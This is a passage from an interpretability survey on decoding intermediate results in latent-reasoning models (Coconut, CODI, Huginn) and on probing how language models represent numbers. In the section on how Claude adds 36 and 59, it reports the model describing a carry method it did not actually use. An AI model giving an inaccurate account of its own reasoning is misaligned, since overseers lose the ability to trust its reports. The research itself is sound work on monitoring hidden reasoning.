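On the logic puzzles, the models' answers are nearly always determined before the first vector. Consistent with this, replacing each vector with its average over many questions changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 points. The same replacement lowered accuracy on arithmetic by 25 to 32 points in three of the four models and by 6 points in the fourth, Coconut on Llama.

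This weakens the popular account that Coconut explores many paths at once. Hao and colleagues suggested it after seeing the probabilities of several ProsQA categories in the vectors, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the category with the highest probability was usually just the model's final answer. PrOntoQA doesn't require a search. Each category belongs to one or more broader ones, and a model can solve every puzzle by always moving to the broader category that belongs to the most others. That category is also the one the question mentions most.

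For this reason, Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded only the arithmetic models. They also trained models that could answer directly, reason in text first, or reason in vectors first, so that all three modes shared the same training. On arithmetic, reasoning in vectors scored 5.9 points higher than answering directly in CODI on GPT-2, but 2.4 points lower in CODI on Llama, where an earlier test by other researchers had found a gain of 4.9 points. In Coconut, the two modes were within a point of each other. So although a model trained only to answer after six vectors does its computation in them, a similar model can learn to do about as well in its ordinary layers.

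### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to the final-layer vectors and kept the top ten tokens from each. Since these vectors come from the last layer, the lens makes no assumption about missing layers. Coconut on GPT-2 got Carmen's question right, and its vectors gave these lists:

| Vector | Among the top three tokens | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
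| 1 | 3 and 10 | Numbers to multiply |
| 2 | 30, in first place | 10 × 3 |
| 3 | "whereas" | None |
| 4 | 5 and 8 | Numbers to multiply |
| 5 | 40, in first place | 5 × 8 |
| 6 | 30 | Earlier result, needed again |
| 7 | 70, in first place | 30 + 40 |

(There are seven lists because the start marker produces a vector before the model has fed any back.)

A search that works backwards from the answer checked over a thousand problems. It confirms that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. It then looks in the vectors for 30 and 40, for 5 and 8 somewhere before 40, and for 10 and 3 somewhere before 30. It counts the solution as found only if every number appears in a workable order. It ignores + and ×, which rarely appear in the lists.

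In Coconut on GPT-2, the search found the reference solution for 54% of correctly answered questions. Many problems have more than one valid solution, and accepting any of these (a median of five per problem) raised the share to 65%. Some models seem to store only results and fetch the other numbers from the question. Letting the search take those numbers from the question too raised the share to 93%.

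Results for the other three models depend heavily on that last allowance. The search found a solution for 65–71% of their correct answers with it and 8–17% without it. A CODI example shows why. The question asks the cost of eating 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, at 4 yogurts for $5. That takes 60 yogurts, or 15 packs, which cost $75. The lens ranks 60 first in vector 1 and 15 first in vectors 3, 5 and 7, but it doesn't recover the numbers printed in the question. It still reads out the intermediate values well, since 60 and 15 are the only quantities the model has to work out before the answer.

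As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems per question, each with the same number of steps, and found one in only 2–8% of cases. This shows that ten tokens per vector are not enough to spell out any solution, but the control is fairly easy to beat. The search requires the solution's final number to be among the top ten tokens at the answer position, which is always true of the right solution to a correctly answered question and usually false of a solution to another problem. The numbers in the question also help the right solution far more than an unrelated one. A harder control would use wrong solutions built from the question's own numbers.

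The same requirement affects the results for wrong answers, where the search found a correct solution 24–36% of the time. For 44–54% of wrong answers, the correct answer isn't among the top ten at the answer position, so the search fails immediately. Among the rest, the success rate must be between about 40% and 80%. The correct working may therefore be present in more than 24–36% of wrong answers.

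Some of these cases show what went wrong. In one, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so Bailey started with 100 − 40 = $60. Coconut answered 140. Its second vector has 40 in first place, but 140 dominates from the fifth vector on, and 60 appears only near the end, in fifth place. The model calculated the total allowance correctly but added it to 100 instead of subtracting it.

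When the search fails on a problem the model answered correctly, there is often an ordinary explanation. In one problem, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46. The model appears to add all three numbers in one step, so 76 never shows up. In another, the solution writes 30% as 30/100, while the vectors contain only "30". In a third, the expected 21 is missing, but "210" and "2100" are in the last list. Some of these misses occur because the lens can only show single tokens, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the true share of readable solutions is higher than their search found.

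### Proposing steps and checking them

The backward search needs a reference solution, which someone monitoring a model wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, tries to infer the equations from the lists. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each vector as the result of a step, then tries every combination of two or three available numbers that would produce it. The available numbers can come from the question, from earlier steps or from the list one or two vectors back.

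Many combinations give the same number by coincidence, so each candidate has to pass a test. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The answer is (22 + 17) × 10 = 390. In CODI on Llama, the third vector has 17 as its top number. This could be 22 − 5, but it could also be 5 + 22 − 10. Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed one number in the question at a time and read the same vector again:

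| Change to the question | If 5 + 22 − 10 | If 22 − 5 | Top number in vector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The wrong equation predicts only the first of these correctly. Changing the 10 doesn't test 22 − 5, so they changed 22 to 21 instead, and the vector gave the expected 16. Of the other two steps, 22 + 17 = 39 passed all three of its tests and 39 × 10 = 390 passed two of three.

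Forward chaining finds a complete chain of equations for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 if each step has to pass one of three tests, 84% if it has to pass two, and 67% if it has to pass all three. Requiring one pass is too lenient, because it would accept 5 + 22 − 10. Requiring all three is probably too strict, because a test also fails when the model makes a mistake on the edited question. For example, when Izzy had 6 fewer medals in the edited question, vector 3 correctly gave 16, but vector 5 gave 40 instead of 38. Requiring two passes seems most reasonable.

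The test is a big improvement on finding a number in a list, because a token that ranks high on every prompt, or that matches the expected value by luck, wouldn't change to the right new value when the question changes. But the method requires problems in which every number is a single token and differs from the others, and each step depends on something in the question that can be edited. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems qualified, so the success rates may not hold for the rest.

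CODI gave similar results on GPT-2 and Llama, but with Coconut the share of verified solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower on Llama than on GPT-2. Verified chains were much rarer for wrong answers than for correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points with Coconut on GPT-2. A missing chain could therefore be a useful sign that an answer is wrong, even to someone who can't tell which step failed.

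Editing the question changes everything the model computes, so a vector that tracks 22 − 5 might still play no part in the answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that finding a solution with either search does not show that the model uses it.

### Where CODI keeps its results

In the medal problem, the intermediate results are in vectors 3 and 5. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that earlier researchers had found this pattern across three-step problems with CODI on Llama, and had confirmed by replacing vectors that the model needs those values. Forward chaining relies on this pattern because it assumes that a vector performs the same step after a number in the question changes.

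In *Scratchpad Thinking*, Goyal and colleagues (2025) proposed that CODI with GPT-2 alternates between a vector that stores the numbers for the next step and a vector that computes with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar alternation in that model, as in the yogurt example. They didn't find it in Coconut, and in CODI with Llama, vectors that contain results don't clearly alternate with vectors that don't.

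The pattern also doesn't seem to come from CODI's training. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared latent reasoning models with controls on the same arithmetic. Among the GPT-2 models, a similar alternation appeared in Coconut and even in a model trained only on written reasoning when the researchers made them use vector positions. CODI itself didn't alternate when it was built on Llama.

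Their most informative control is a model that never feeds a vector back. It is trained in the same stages as Coconut, but its reasoning positions hold learned placeholder tokens, similar to the filler tokens in the earlier experiments. On GPT-2, the logit lens showed correct intermediate results more often in this model than in CODI. So finding 30 and 40 at the reasoning positions shows that the model computes them, but not that it does so by passing vectors from step to step.

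Aswal and colleagues also measured how arithmetic accuracy changes when they remove the reasoning positions altogether:

| Model | GPT-2 small | Positions removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Placeholder tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Coconut with shuffled training stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 51.7% | 49.4% |

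The last row shows Coconut trained with partly mixed stages, so that it sometimes returns to examples with more or fewer written steps. On Llama, this model is the most accurate of the four, yet the logit lens finds almost no intermediate results in it, fewer than in a model with no such training. Removing its vectors lowers its accuracy by only two points, so it probably does most of its computation elsewhere. On GPT-2, the same training produced a model with readable alternation that is more accurate without its vectors, so how readable the vectors are is a poor guide to how much they contribute.

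Aswal and colleagues found little sign that one vector holds several intermediate results at once. They also checked whether each vector matches the written step at the same position, and the match got sharply worse for later steps in every model. This position-by-position test is strict for CODI, which tends to leave a vector between one result and the next.

### Stricter scoring and longer problems

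*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) scored Coconut and CODI by a stricter rule. Every intermediate result in the reference solution must be the top token of some vector, and the results must appear in order. Coconut met this rule on 19.1% of questions and CODI on 38.5%.

These rates are much lower than the 65–93% from the backward search, but they cover all questions, not only the ones the model got right. CODI gets about 56% right. If all its successes came from those questions, the rate among them would be about 69%, within the range Dilgren and Wiegreffe found. Coconut's rate among correct answers would be at most about 53%, so the stricter rule probably makes a difference for that model.

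Longer solutions are harder to read. In Coconut on GPT-2, the share of correct answers for which a complete solution could be read fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones. In CODI on GPT-2, it fell from 85% to 20%. Some decline is inevitable because longer solutions contain more numbers to find. But if each step had the same chance of being readable, CODI's 85% for two steps would imply about 67% for five, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain its drop to 20%.

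Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity for long solutions. The number of vectors may contribute to that limit. If CODI stores a result in every other vector, six or seven vectors can hold only three or four results. To solve a problem with more steps correctly, the model must then combine steps or do some of them elsewhere.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found something similar in CODI on a cleaner task, a chain of calculations where each result feeds into the next and only one route leads to the answer. On two-step chains, the intermediate values were readable. On longer chains, the middle values were missing, and the model did the last step at the answer position, after the latent reasoning had ended. Liang and Pan used trained probes and attention patterns as well as the logit lens, so it is less likely that the lens simply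 failed to detect the missing values.

Larger models need their own checks. The model page *Qwen3-8B · CODI multi-hop recall* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with CODI to recall chains of facts, such as walks across national borders. Its makers retrained it with some of the walks held back and found that it had memorised the walks rather than learned to work through them. A lens might find every "intermediate" country in such a model even if the model does no step-by-step reasoning.

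### Models that repeat their layers

Another kind of latent reasoning model sends the vector at each position through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, without adding positions. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this type. Huginn has two opening blocks, four repeated blocks, and two closing blocks. With 16 repetitions, a vector passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

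Lu and colleagues decoded the vector after every block in two ways. One was the ordinary logit lens. The other, the coda lens, first sends the vector through the two closing blocks, which the model itself uses to prepare its output. On simple sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, the two lenses gave opposite results depending on the block:

| Vector taken after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated block | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
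| Fourth repeated block | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1" |

A researcher who used only the logit lens after the fourth block would conclude that the model isn't computing with numbers. That block's output has to work as input to both the next loop and the closing blocks, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this is why its vectors look so different. The coordinates change and change back within every loop, whereas in an ordinary transformer they drift over dozens of layers.

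They then looked for intermediate steps in 67 problems that Huginn got right, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where 6 should come before 7. Using the block that suited each lens best, they found that both numbers rose quickly in the rankings over the first few repetitions. The final answer generally ranked above the intermediate result, though in most examples the two swapped places around the sixth repetition. They concluded there was little evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

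The test has limited power, though. All the numbers are single digits, and a model about to print a digit is likely to raise all ten in the ranking. Using an unrelated digit as the control could have revealed this, but the control was the word "the". There may also have been little reasoning to find. Huginn solved about 5% of ordinary school problems without writing out its steps, however many times it repeated its layers, and at least 25% when it wrote them out.

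Much smaller looped models gave almost the opposite result. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained three-layer models on tasks in which a starting value goes through a series of operations. In one task, the model starts at an entity and follows a chain of relations to other entities. In another, it updates a number:

new value = (old value × next input + 1) mod M

If M is 10, the starting value is 2 and the inputs are 3 and 4, the values are 7 and then 9 (29 mod 10). Training gave the models only the final answer, not the intermediate values.

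On the chains of relations, the logit lens nevertheless recovered every intermediate entity as the top token in one of the two designs. The current entity always appeared at the position where the model gives its answer, and each loop replaced it with the next one. This was still true for 15-token inputs, although training inputs had at most 12 tokens. In the other design, the values moved along the input, and each entity appeared at the position of the relation that leads to it. The entities' probabilities peaked at about 0.95–1.00 for chain lengths seen in training and at 0.90–0.92 for longer chains.

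These tasks are ideal for a vocabulary readout because every intermediate value is also a possible answer with its own token. In the first design, the number of loops depends on the length of the input. The model must have a printable value after about four loops to answer a four-step question, and it runs the same layers on longer questions. This is a good reason to expect its intermediate values to look like answers. No similar constraint requires Huginn to represent an intermediate 6 in printable form before it reaches 7.

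Even here, correct answers don't guarantee readable steps. Liang and colleagues found that on some tasks the models could skip intermediate values by exploiting the structure of the problem. A model could do this in the number task by ignoring everything before the last 0, because an input of 0 sets the value to 1 whatever it was before.

### Are the vectors readable only because of the written solutions?

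Coconut and CODI learn from solutions in which intermediate values such as 30 and 40 appear as written tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that this may be why the logit lens works on these models, and that models trained without such solutions may be much harder to read. Fang and Marks had a similar worry about their cipher model.

Aswal and colleagues found almost no intermediate results at the reasoning positions in untrained GPT-2, but a moderate number in GPT-2 trained only on written solutions, even though it had never learned to use those positions. Chang and colleagues compared Coconut-style vectors with the model's internal states while it reads the same solution in writing. A single linear map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. Part of that gain could come from features that all written steps share, so it doesn't show that the map recovers the particular numbers.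 The top token of a vector matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time, and removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers.

However, training on written solutions can't fully explain why some models are readable. The Coconut model with shuffled stages learned from the same solutions and was almost unreadable on Llama. The small looped models were almost perfectly readable without any training on intermediate steps, but their task forced intermediate values into the same form as answers.

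Training from scratch can also produce vectors that a single-value readout would misread. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe work by Zhu and colleagues on a two-layer Coconut model with no earlier language training. On a version of the ProsQA puzzles, the model's vectors resembled the average of all the categories reachable so far. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found parallel search in models trained from scratch, but not in fine-tuned ones. If a readout of a model trained from scratch shows five categories near the top, that list could accurately describe the model's state, and picking only the first would be a mistake.

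Some developers try to design models whose vectors people can read. The model in *J-CoT* (2026) passes a set of weights over vocabulary items from one round of computation to the next, so a reader can see which words it passes on. Within each round, it still computes with ordinary vectors.

Ouali and colleagues took a different approach with FLaRe, a model that produces eight vectors together. A separate language model, trained as a decoder, turns these vectors back into equations. The equations contained all the reference results in order for 48.6% of questions, compared with 38.5% for CODI. They also led to the right answer more often than FLaRe's own replies did (62.6% against 59.1%). Ouali and colleagues note that the decoder can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution. As with Sonnet and the element lists, it is therefore unclear how much of the solution was in the vectors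 and how much the decoder supplied.

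## Probes that read numbers without going through the vocabulary

The logit lens and similar methods return only tokens, but researchers can train a probe to return any quantity they have labels for, such as a ten-digit number, one of its digits or the carry in a sum. Training usually requires hundreds or thousands of labeled examples.

### How a probe learns

Researchers run the model on many prompts, save the vector h from the same layer and token position each time, and pair it with the true value y. The simplest probe for a quantity is a linear regression:

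ŷ = w · h + b

Here ŷ is the estimate, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. If h = (1, 2), w = (10, 12) and b = 0, the estimate is 10 × 1 + 12 × 2 = 34. Researchers fit w and b to make the squared errors small, often with a penalty on large weights, and leave the language model unchanged. They then score the probe on examples outside its training set.

For labels from a fixed set, such as the ten digits, a linear classifier learns separate weights for each label k:

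score_k = w_k · h + b_k

The probe's reading is the label with the highest score. The logit lens works almost the same way, using the rows of W_U as weights. But the model learned those rows to predict the next token, while a probe learns its weights from the labels. A probe can therefore pick up information that doesn't affect the logit lens scores, like the 7 in the toy vector (1, 2, 7).

### Magnitudes, digits and waves

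A regression works well if a model stores numbers along a line, with larger ones further along. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested this on LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, using addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Because the range was so wide, their probe predicted the logarithm of each number. In every layer, its predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true number.

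The strong correlation is less impressive than it looks because, if the numbers of each length are spread evenly, digit count alone would explain about 99% of the variance in a number's logarithm. The predictions clustered by digit count in the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B and were most accurate in the middle layers.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the arithmetic mistakes models make. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the model represented numbers as noisy magnitudes, its wrong answers would instead be slightly too high or too low.

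They therefore looked for each digit separately, with a probe that places the ten digits around a circle, 36° apart, so that 9 is next to 0. The probe learns two directions, u and v, that turn the vector into a point on this circle:

(u · h, v · h) ≈ (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

The angle of the point gives the digit d. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each whole number, was right less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999, so its input doesn't split 375 into digits, and the model must have learned to do this in training.

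Some properties of numbers repeat at regular intervals, such as the last digit, which repeats every ten numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for such patterns in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model was 99.74% accurate. They multiplied each layer's updates by the output matrix, without using probes, and split the resulting number scores into waves of different periods. Slow waves raised the scores of all the numbers near the answer, while fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of numbers that shared a property with the answer, such as being even. For 15 + 93, the slow waves raise the scores of numbers around 108, and the fast ones separate 108 from its neighbours.

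Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, put the line and the waves into one formula for a number a:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

The first entry of B(a) grows steadily with a, and each cosine–sine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers. With a single period, the points trace a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives nine entries. They fitted a matrix that turns B(a) into the model's vector for a, using numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

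The helix fit was judged by its effect on the answer, and no decoding error was reported. In GPT-J, the fitted helix had up to 86% of the real vector's effect on the correct sum when substituted for it, compared with 37% for a polynomial with as many terms. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix had only 66% of the real vector's effect, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

### From a rough size and an angle to an exact number

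A rough magnitude and a precise angle are enough to identify a number exactly. Suppose a regression gives 34, with an error of at most 4, and a circular probe with period 10 gives the point (−0.81, −0.59). The angle of that point is 216°, and successive digits are 36° apart, so the last digit is 216 / 36 = 6. The only number between 30 and 38 that ends in 6 is 36.

The angle could be off by almost 18° without changing the digit. The magnitude could also be somewhat off, but an error of up to 10 would give a range of 24 to 44, which includes both 26 and 36.

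A linear regression can't read digits spaced 36° apart on a circle because no single direction puts them in order. For example, 1 and 4 are at the same height (sin 36° = sin 144°). A linear classifier can read them because it has a direction for each digit. A point at 216° scores 1 in the direction of 6, 0.81 in the directions of 5 and 7, and −1 in the direction of 1.

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe around this periodic code. They tested it on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have a token for each number from 0 to 999. For every candidate number n, the probe calculates

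score(n) = (W_out s_n) · (W_in h)

where s_n is a fixed list of sines and cosines for n, and training sets the two matrices. The highest-scoring number is the reading. Each model has only one input vector for "42", so a probe that had to learn each number from examples could never identify a held-out one. This probe can, because the waves already define a code for every number.

The probe's accuracy on held-out numbers was close to perfect in almost every model. In Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The clear exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors don't follow the wave pattern. That model still gets only 0.05% of simple additions wrong, so a probe that assumes the wrong encoding can fail on a model that handles numbers well.

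These vectors come from the model's input table, before any layer has processed them. In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary text about topics such as medicine and cooking. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and was lower mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on bare arithmetic, but those trained on bare arithmetic did not work well on ordinary text.

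### Results the model has computed

Researchers have also trained probes on results that the model must compute, unlike numbers in the prompt, which are not intermediate values because the model only has to copy them.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and probed the vector at the equals sign for the first digit of the sum. Linear regression failed in every layer, as expected if the digits lie on a circle. A circular probe, a linear classifier and a small neural network each predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy in the last few layers.

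The probes also predicted the true digit more than 90% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the 800 sums so that the model got about half wrong. A probe that read only the model's own answer would have found the true digit about half the time. The vectors must therefore contain information about the correct sum that the model does not use successfully. By comparing the two readings, Sun and colleagues could predict with over 90% accuracy whether an answer would be wrong.

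Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on prompts such as "The result of 12 × 8 is". Their best probe recovered over 80% of products. Zhou and colleagues had used the logit lens and seen the answer improve gradually from layer to layer, but the probe also recovered accurate sums earlier in the network than their account would suggest.

Some intermediate values in a sum, such as the carry, never need a number token of their own. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) probes for the carry, the true digit, the digit the model predicts, and each column's total before the carry is added. The carry the model actually used is harder to label, so the paper infers it from mistakes. If the model writes 8 for a column of 3 + 4 with no carry due, it has probably added a carry of 1. This assumes that the error comes from the carry and not from adding the two digits.

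### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A probe may return an exact sum even though the model has not computed that sum in any one place. In 2025, Anthropic researchers split Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into features and traced which features influenced which others as the model added 36 and 59.

The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computed the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combined the two results and answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which differs from the method the tracing showed.

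Before the two paths meet, the vector at the equals sign could contain "near 92" and "ends in 5" but no feature for 95. A probe that combines a magnitude with an angle would still return 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The reading would be correct, but the probe would have done the last step of the addition. This could also explain some of the accurate sums that Štefánik and colleagues found early in the network.

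Whether such a vector "contains" 95 is partly a matter of definition. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, models add numbers by adding angles on circles, as on a clock. With a period of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, or 180° after a full turn, so the last digit is 5. The size and the last digit are then two parts of one code for 95. At some layers of GPT-J, replacing the last token's vector with a nine-term helix fit for a + b worked better than replacing it with a fit that used 27 unrestricted directions.

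The same kind of tracing helps explain why the logit lens often finds intermediate results. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed (4 + 5) × 3, its features for 4 + 5 promoted the output "9" by default and also supplied the 9 for the multiplication. This default effect would make an intermediate result rank high in the logit lens. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) found that the intermediate result ranked high in 63.6% of 4,401 prompts tested on LLaMA 3.2-3B.

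### Has the probe learned the task itself?

The main objection to probes is that their accuracy may reflect what the probe can compute more than what the model does. If a vector holds 36 and 59 separately, a flexible enough probe could learn to add them and output 95, even if the model hasn't computed the sum. A probe can also read a value that the model doesn't use. Zhu and colleagues could read the first number of a sum at every later position, but changing the vectors at later words in the question had almost no effect on the answer, except at the last token. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which uses linear probes to study column addition, gives the same warning about its own results.

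Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for the first problem. They worked on parts of speech, where a probe labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in all sentences. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

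selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before the current generation:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

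Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels make the task unnatural, because a word like "love" always gets the same label even though it can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested it was selective. A model's vectors normally identify the word, so a high control score need not mean that the probe did the memorising.

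The control must also allow for any shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a vector from written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position, so control probes can use position too. The real probes beat these controls by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

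### How number probes do on these tests

Probes for numbers in the prompt do well on control tests. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the number vectors or replaced them with random ones, the probes' accuracy was zero. Any probe should fail on held-out numbers in this control, because it can't predict a random label it never saw in training. The result mainly confirms that the test numbers did not leak into training. The probes' success on held-out numbers with the real vectors is stronger evidence, because memorisation can't explain it.

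Changing the base is another control. A number's digits are as well defined in base 9 as in base 10, so a probe that could learn any function of the number should read both. Levy and Geva found that accuracy in most other bases was at most about 20%. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the same circular probe read last digits with 84% accuracy from the input vectors of a model trained to add nine-digit numbers, but with only 11% accuracy, about chance, from those of a model trained on three-digit numbers. The probe and labels were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

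Computed results are harder to test because a probe can read the operands and work out the result from them. The equivalent control task assigns a random value to each pair of operands and tests whether a probe can read that too. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) applied this test to Qwen2.5-7B on sums and differences of single digits. Just before the model wrote the result, a probe read it almost perfectly, but also read four random functions of the same two digits with 99–100% accuracy. The probe's selectivity was therefore about zero, although the model was certainly computing the result. Merin could still distinguish the real result by how much of the variation in the vectors it explained.

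The same study also checks a probe by comparing it with one that receives only the digits of the operands, without the model's vector. Any advantage over this baseline shows that the model has combined the operands in some way. Merin tried this on word problems such as one in which Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The unwritten intermediate value is 60 and the answer is 47. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that repeats its layers, a probe read the last digit of the intermediate value 21 percentage points better than the baseline. But 60 is also 47 + 13, so the probe might be reading the answer and adding back a number from the question, and no choice of label can separate the two explanations.

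In a different check, Sun and colleagues found that a small neural network could read each operand digit of their three-digit sums with 88–100% accuracy by layer 5, but probes for the sum only did well much later. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded as soon as the operands were readable, so the delay is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. The model might still gradually mix the operands into a form from which a probe can easily extract many functions, as Merin found in Qwen.

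The division results are more suspect. Štefánik and colleagues found that when the model's answer was wrong, a probe at some layer still gave the correct result for 26.3% of products and 94.4% of quotients. It would be surprising if the model nearly always represented the correct quotient when it answered wrongly. The probe had a chance to succeed at every layer. Whole-number quotients are also often small, so the probe may have learned which answers are common.

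A failed probe can be just as misleading, because the number may still be present. Merin took school maths questions and made ten copies of each that differed only in the last digit of one number. Merin then subtracted the average of the ten vectors at the last prompt token from each vector, and a probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of at least 79% in each of four models. An ordinary probe, given one question at a time, reached 12–27%, where chance is 10%, and at most 52% even with about 45,000 training questions. The digit was present, but the differences between questions were much larger than the differences between digits. On bare additions, where only the numbers change, ordinary probes read the operands with 96–100% accuracy.

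### What a vocabulary projection leaves out

Probes can also measure how much information a vocabulary readout misses. Štefánik and colleagues compared their probe with the tuned lens on Llama 3.2 1B, using long numbers that take several tokens. From the vector at the last token, the probe recovered the token before it 99% of the time. The tuned lens recovered that token about 50% of the time at best, and no tokens more than two positions back. The probe recovered little from five tokens back. Some of the gap between the methods arises because the probe was trained to recover earlier tokens, while the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output.

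*What do your logits know?* makes a broader comparison with models that take images as well as text. The researchers showed each model a picture of three to ten simple objects and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover details of the picture from either the full vector or a limited set of token scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results include:

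| Input to the probe | Average error in counting the other objects | Colour of the object in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector at the best layer | 0.60 | 85% |
| Tuned lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 1.13 | 62% |
| Two highest final scores | 1.78 | 14% |
| Roughly 70 highest final scores | 1.27 | 85% |
| Roughly 550 highest final scores | 0.84 | 85% |
| Baseline without any input | 2.00 | 12% |

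Of these, the count is the closest to an intermediate number, and probe performance drops most for it when the input is limited to the highest scores. Given only the top two scores, the probe does little better than the baseline. Given about 550, it recovers most of what the full vector provides, even though the question never asked for a count. The comparison slightly favors the full vector, which comes from whichever layer worked best, while the scores come from the last layer.

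In principle, projecting onto the vocabulary need not lose much information. An output matrix like DeepSeek V3's has far more rows than columns, so one can generally recover the normalised vector from the full set of scores. Most of the loss comes from keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. A person or a judge who reads that shortened list loses more than these probes do, because the probes use the exact value of every score. For example, a small shift in the scores of 550 unrelated tokens may reveal that there are six objects in the picture, even if none of those tokens is "six".

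## Models trained to describe activations in sentences

A probe returns only the quantity that researchers trained it to predict, and a vocabulary readout returns only single tokens. Neither works well for an intermediate value that is a phrase, a relation or a plan. One prompt in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", a model should first identify a black hole. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" loses the word order, since "hole black" has the same average.

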